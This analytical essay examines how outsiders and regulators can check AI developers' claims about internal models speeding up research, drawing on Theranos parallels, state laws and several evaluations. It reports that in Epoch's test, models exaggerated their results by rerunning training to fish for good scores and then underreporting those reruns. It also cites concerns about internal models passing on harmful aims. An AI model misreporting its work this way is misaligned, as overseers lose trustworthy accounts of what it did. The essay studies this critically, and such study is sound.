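Anyone can test a released AI model in much the same way. As with Theranos, the customer may not know which version of a system produced an answer or how much computing power it used. The results describe only the public model, but they indicate the least a developer can do internally, because its best internal model is presumably at least as good as the one it sells. The developer would therefore struggle to convince people that its systems cannot do something its customers see every day.

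Outsiders can sometimes test a company's internal model by checking the work it produces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

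Lean is a program for checking mathematical proofs. The author writes the argument in a formal language, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A reader can therefore check a result without trusting OpenAI or following every line. They only have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the paper describes, and that the code does not assume what it was meant to prove. The remaining 400 or so papers need human readers, who work more slowly and can miss things.

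No Theranos demonstration was nearly as strong evidence as this release. A guest who received a plausible cholesterol result could not tell whether it was right, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the machine that wrote it. Hidden experts are also unlikely to have produced so many results, because OpenAI would have needed a large group of mathematicians who could solve problems their colleagues had failed to solve and who were willing to have their work credited to a model. The release therefore shows that OpenAI had a system that could do original mathematics on a large scale.

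The correct proofs do not establish what the work cost. The model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and made progress on 9% of them. If each attempt cost $100 in computing, the project would have cost $400,000, or about $1,100 for each problem with a useful result. At $10,000 an attempt, it would have cost $40 million, or about $108,000 for each. The difference matters because a company can use a cheap system on everything it does but has to reserve an expensive one for special cases.

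The release gives even less information about how much the model speeds up AI research. A mathematician can often recognize a correct proof as soon as it is finished, while an AI researcher may have to train a model for weeks to learn whether an idea works. The model also worked on existing problems, but AI researchers have to decide which questions are worth the computing time. If mathematical work takes up 5% of a research project, a model that did that part instantly would shorten the project by only 5%. It might help much more by improving the experiments, but the proofs give no evidence of that.

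Also, the public could check the proofs only because OpenAI posted them. A developer that wanted to understate its abilities could have kept them private.

### Why internal use is hard to see

Theranos's customers took their results to doctors, who sometimes noticed that a number made no sense. When an AI developer uses a model on its own research, the results stay inside the company. Outsiders can look at its purchases of chips and electricity, its hiring, and how often it releases better models. But a company that releases models faster may have more chips, and one that stops hiring researchers may be short of money. The best evidence also tends to come late, because a model released today reflects the company's research from months ago.

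*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Stix and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research published in April 2025, was an early attempt to work out what to do about this. They argued that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that build them, and that almost nobody had planned how to govern this period. Two of their main concerns were that a company might use a model with harmful aims to help build its successors, which could pass those aims on, and that a company could gain a great deal of power from its internal systems without anyone outside noticing. They drew on other industries where regulators control dangerous work before a product reaches the market, for example in laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

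Kwon and Casper took up the legal side in January 2026 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which examined American and European rules. They identified three gaps:

- Some rules are unclear about whether they cover a model that only the developer uses.
- Many assessments describe a system at one moment, although a developer can keep changing an internal system afterwards.
- Regulators depend on developers to tell them what is happening, so they may not know that there is anything to investigate.

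Theranos had a version of each problem. Its tests fell between two agencies, its inspectors came about every two years, and the company had considerable control over what they saw in 2013. Kwon and Casper also said such gaps are hard to close because a regulator that wants to set a limit on internal use needs something it can measure, and developers have little reason to volunteer information that could bring tighter rules.

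### What AI laws require

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws relevant to these gaps. The dates and duties below come from the laws and from two summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main reporting duties for large developers | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
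| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |

None of these laws appears to require a developer to measure or report how much its models speed up its research. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A model doubling the pace of research does not count as one.

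SB 53 also has a gap like the one for laboratory-developed tests. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company. A model that only staff use doesn't trigger the report, just as a machine that Theranos never sold did not need FDA clearance. The confidential risk summaries that large developers send to California officials do cover internal use, but they need not mention the pace of research.

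Audits could cover research capability indirectly, through safety frameworks. Some frameworks, like OpenAI's, have thresholds for automated AI research, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An Illinois auditor who checks a developer against such a framework might therefore ask how the developer measured its research capability. The answer could be useful even if the auditor reported only that the developer had followed its policy.

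However, the developer writes the framework and can move the threshold, as Theranos did when it raised its limit on the CV from 15% to 20%. California requires large developers to publish any material change within 30 days and to justify it. The public could see that a developer had loosened its standard, but it might not learn whether a model had been about to cross the old one.

These laws also lack anything quite like a CMS inspection. CMS could compare the two versions of Theranos's plan because its inspectors had seen the first one at the laboratory. An official who sees only the documents a developer sends would usually have just the later version.

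A regulator could also borrow the idea of proficiency testing. It could send several developers the same unpublished research tasks, with fixed limits on time and computing, and compare their internal models' answers. This would show whether one company's models were far ahead of what it had told the public, though it would not directly measure a speedup. The regulator would have to watch the test so that no developer could substitute an older model or its best researchers.

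## Working through a claim that internal AI speeds up research

Until regulators can run such tests, outsiders usually have only a developer's own figure for how much AI speeds up its research. Suppose a developer, Company X, announces that an unreleased model has made its research three times as fast and that the details are secret. An outsider can still ask what the company timed, what baseline it used, which work the figure covers and who measured it.

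### What Company X timed

"Three times as fast" could describe a single task, such as fixing a bug, or a whole project from first idea to final result. It could also describe how quickly the company's models improve. A threefold gain is much easier to achieve on a task than on a project, because a project also includes meetings, waiting for experiments and pursuing ideas that fail.

Even if staff time their tasks correctly, their figures can overstate how much AI speeds up research, because AI can change which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 40 hours without AI, and the other 10 on charts and dashboards that would have taken 80. She has done 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40, so she can honestly report a speedup of 3. But without AI she would have skipped the charts and dashboards and finished the same important work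 in the same week, so they are all she has gained.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question's wording. Company X could therefore get its figure from an ordinary staff survey, and asking about value instead of speed might lower it by a third or more.

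Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

### What it used as a baseline

Company X's staff probably no longer do research without AI, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, or measure it in an experiment.

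People can be very bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, a speedup factor of 0.84.

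AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant because they got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work. Company X's staff may have more experience with AI, but they would be estimating how long projects would have taken without it, and nobody had done those projects that way.

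METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18% and the new recruits' time by 4%, but the data were consistent with no effect in either group. METR considered these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

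*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) compared two models, so nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Because METR set the task, nobody could keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the study.

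This design does not measure the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as they were with no AI (1.5 × 1.8). A company could honestly report either 1.8 or 2.7 for the same model, so Company X's figure means little until the company states the baseline.

### Which work the figure covers

Suppose Company X's model really does make some work ten times as fast. The effect on research as a whole depends on how much of it consists of that work. If p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is the speedup on that share, the overall speedup S is:

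S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The term 1 − p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up, and p / s is the share that the sped-up work still takes. For example, if AI makes 40% of a ten-week project ten times as fast, that work takes 0.4 weeks and the other work still takes six. The project takes 6.4 weeks, a speedup of about 1.56. If AI did its part instantly, the speedup would be only about 1.67.

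To be three times as fast, Company X has to finish a ten-week project in three and a third weeks. The work that AI doesn't speed up can't take longer than that, so AI must speed up work that took at least two-thirds of the original time. In practice the share has to be higher, because the sped-up work still takes some time.

| Speedup on the affected work (s) | Share of the original time AI must affect (p) for a threefold gain |
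|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 67% |

Company X may not know p. If it asks staff how they divide their time today, it will get the wrong answer, because AI has already shrunk the share of time spent on the work it affects. In the ten-week project, that share falls from 40% to about 6%. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Company X could use this list to specify what its figure covers, but it would still need to know how long each task used to take.

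The share of code that AI writes, such as the figure Google gave investors, can't be used as p, because p is a share of time. Suppose programming took up 30% of researchers' time and AI now writes 90% of the code. If all the code would have taken equally long to write by hand, p would be 27%. Even if AI wrote its part instantly and nobody had to check it, research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The 90% may also include code that nobody would have written by hand, like the researcher's dashboards.

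Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments, which may run for weeks on chips that other teams also want. An AI system that writes the code for an experiment in minutes does not by itself make the experiment run faster. If it helps every team prepare experiments ten times as fast, the queue for the chips may get longer.

Suppose the six unaffected weeks of the ten-week project are all spent waiting for experiments. Company X could not get close to a threefold gain just by speeding up its staff's work. But if the model also chose better experiments, or made them run more efficiently, it might halve the wait. The project would then take 3.4 weeks, a 2.9-fold speedup. Company X could also halve the wait by buying more chips, but it should not credit the model with that improvement.

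### Who measured it

If Company X surveyed its own staff, the survey's design matters a lot. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. METR's concerns included the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In METR's own survey, its employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspected that they knew about the 2025 trial and had lowered their estimates to match reality, though they may have lowered them too far or done different work. METR advised AI companies to ask managers or people who study productivity, who might give less biased answers than individual researchers.

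An outside evaluator has less reason to flatter the company but may have little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks during ten business days of access. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. An evaluator can learn from five tasks whether a model is good at some kinds of research work, but not how much of the company's research consists of that work.

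### Tests of AI as a researcher

Company X probably could not achieve a threefold gain through faster programming alone, so tests of whether AI can develop ideas and choose experiments are especially relevant. Two such tests from October 2026 give quite different impressions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave the task to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

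Fable 5 failed to find an improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method slowed training, and when Epoch compared the two methods after similar training times, the figure was only 15%. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper did better but still did not match its result, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

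Fable 5 and Sol also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. If Company X relies on such write-ups to count its model's successes, it could overstate its speedup without any employee intending to.

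Epoch compared the models with successful human research, which is a demanding standard because many human projects fail. It also used only one human method, so the models might have come closer to a different one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of designing experiments and learning from the results. Each model worked on eight research problems. The model described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

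If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

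Having a clear score to aim for may have helped the models. Jaffe and Sherburn retested two older models on four of the problems with the scoring method hidden. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The lower multipliers also make the models look worse than they should, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

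Jaffe and Sherburn also found a weakness in how the models interpreted results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Test | Who did the work | What it measured | Result |
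|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | People, with and without AI | Time to finish their own programming tasks | 19% longer with AI |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | People, with an older or a newer model | Time to reach the same result on one task | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |
| Owen and Bye | AI alone | Share of a human method's gain | At most 15% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | AI choosing experiments for a coding agent | Chip time needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient |

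Part of the explanation is that the programmers in the 2025 trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations older than Opus 5.5. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.

The two October 2026 tests differ mainly in what they required. Epoch asked for a new method, whereas a model could do well on TasteVal by adjusting and combining existing ones. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and it labeled none as containing a newly invented component. The human experts' solutions did not contain one either, so the result shows only that the test did not require invention.

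AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents across the field now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that AI research can be much messier. A model can therefore be excellent at refining a known method but poor at finding a new one.

None of these tests measures the overall research speedup, but TasteVal helps show what Company X's claim would require. In the ten-week project, people's work took four weeks and waiting took six. If AI makes that work ten times as fast and chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the project takes about three weeks, a speedup of 3.3. If the 2.3 multiplier is halved on messier problems, the speedup falls to about 1.8. Company X's figure is therefore plausible for research that consists mostly of improving a clear score, but much less plausible for research that depends on new ideas.

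These tests may also lag behind what developers have internally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. METR thought it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. During those weeks, someone relying only on tests of released models would have underestimated what Anthropic had.

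If the recent TasteVal trend continued, a model three months ahead of the best public one would have twice the public model's multiplier. Company X could cite this gap to explain why no public test supports its claim. It might be right, but a company with no such model could give the same explanation.

### If Company X said its model added little

Now suppose Company X's model has made research three times as fast, but the company wants outsiders to think the model adds little. It might be able to mislead them without giving a false number.

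Company X could understate the speedup by choosing a recent baseline. If it replaces its internal model every two months and each version makes research 20% faster than the last, research is about three times as fast after a year (1.2^6 ≈ 3). The company could truthfully announce that its latest model had made research only 20% faster, and many readers would take this as the total effect of AI.

Company X could also run a trial like METR's second one, in which staff choose the tasks and may have to do them without AI. If staff hold back the tasks that AI does best, the trial will show a small gain. The company could report that result accurately without disclosing that staff had held back those tasks. METR, by contrast, published the problem along with its results.

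The company could also answer a different question by stating that the model cannot replace a human researcher. That may be true even if researchers who use the model finish their projects in a third of the time. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead, but a developer that did could make the same argument.

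### Traces outside the company

Outsiders should eventually see signs of a large speedup, or signs that a speedup a company has advertised isn't real. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation.

| What outsiders might notice | What it might suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Company X's new models improve no faster than before | Overstatement | The speedup is recent, and its results have not reached a product |
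| It spends more computing power on research for each improvement | Overstatement | The remaining problems are harder |
| It hires many people for work the model supposedly does | Overstatement | AI has made each researcher more productive, so hiring another is worth more |
| It publishes no discoveries that outsiders can check | Overstatement | Publishing would help rivals |
| Its models improve much faster than before | Understatement | It bought more chips or better training data |
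| It uses far more computing power to run its own models internally | Understatement | Staff are testing a new product for customers |
| Its research output grows while its research staff does not | Understatement | It stopped several projects and moved people to the rest |
| It publishes results in fields where it employs few experts | Understatement | It worked with a university |

The pace of releases may be the most useful of these signs, but it can mislead. A company may hold back a finished model for safety tests, or release several small updates to look busy. Improvement on a fixed set of tests is better evidence than the number of releases. If Company X's research had been three times as fast for two years but its models were still improving at the old pace, the company would need to explain why the faster research hadn't produced faster improvement.

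Computing costs are harder to interpret because the whole industry is growing quickly. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth in early 2026 was equivalent to eightfold over a full year. More revenue pays for more chips, so Company X's computing costs could rise steeply whether or not its model helped with research. A breakdown of these costs into serving customers, training and internal use would be more informative, but companies seldom publish one.

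Even exact hiring numbers could be ambiguous evidence. A company whose model does the routine work may need fewer junior researchers, or it may hire more because each can now supervise several projects. Job advertisements that describe the work would be better evidence than a headcount. If Company X claimed that its model ran all routine experiments but kept advertising for people to run them, outsiders could reasonably ask why.

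Published results can prove that a model did something impressive, as OpenAI's mathematics release did, but a lack of them proves little.

Several signs of a speedup would be stronger evidence than one, provided they did not share a cause. Faster releases, higher computing costs and more published results could all follow from one large investment. Outsiders also cannot expect to measure a speedup precisely. METR had eleven weeks of inside access to Anthropic and still considered both 1.3 and 3 plausible values for how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Public traces might be enough to detect a tenfold speedup that a company had denied, but probably not to tell a threefold speedup from a twofold one.

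### The smallest useful disclosure

Company X could make its claim much easier to check by publishing about a page of information, without revealing how it trained the model or what its projects were about.

| What to publish | An example of what Company X might write |
|---|---|
| What it timed | Whole projects, from approval to final result |
| The baseline | Similar projects in which staff used a named public model |
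| Which projects it counted | All 55 that ended between January and June, including 15 that failed |
| Where the time went | People's work was 40% of the baseline time and is now ten times as fast. Waiting for experiments was 60% and is now twice as fast |
| Who measured it, and how | A team outside the research department used project records, after assigning the models at random |
| The range of uncertainty | Probably between 2.2 and 3.8 times as fast |

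Outsiders could check some of this with arithmetic. To apply the formula to several kinds of work, they would divide each share by its own speedup, add the results, and divide 1 by the total. Here the overall speedup is 1 / (0.4/10 + 0.6/2), or about 2.9, which fits the claim. If Company X had reported that waiting was only 1.2 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 1.9, and its own figures would contradict its announcement.

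Using a public model as the baseline also lets outsiders test the baseline themselves. An outside group could set a research task and have Company X randomly assign half of its participating employees to the public model and half to the internal one. The group could then repeat the public-model test with its own participants of similar experience. If they finished in eight hours and Company X had reported 20, the company might have made its baseline look slow to exaggerate the gain. The group would need an observer at Company X to check the internal model's results, but the observer could record the times and results without seeing the model's weights or training data.

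One task would not represent all of the company's research, so this experiment would only supplement the page of figures. Repeating it with a messy task that has no clear score would be especially useful, since TasteVal suggests that such tasks might give a lower figure.

Some of this information may already exist, which partly answers a developer who might object that collecting it would take too much work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Recording where the time goes would take more work, though a company that announces a threefold speedup should already have some idea of this.

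Even a full set of records might not settle the matter. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence the company redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Company X should therefore publish a range, and outsiders should be suspicious of a precise figure given without one.

A company that wanted to hide a speedup would have no reason to publish any of this. A regulator could require every large developer to fill in the same page each year, using a baseline the regulator chose. If the baseline were a public model from two years earlier, Company X could no longer present a threefold gain as a series of small ones.
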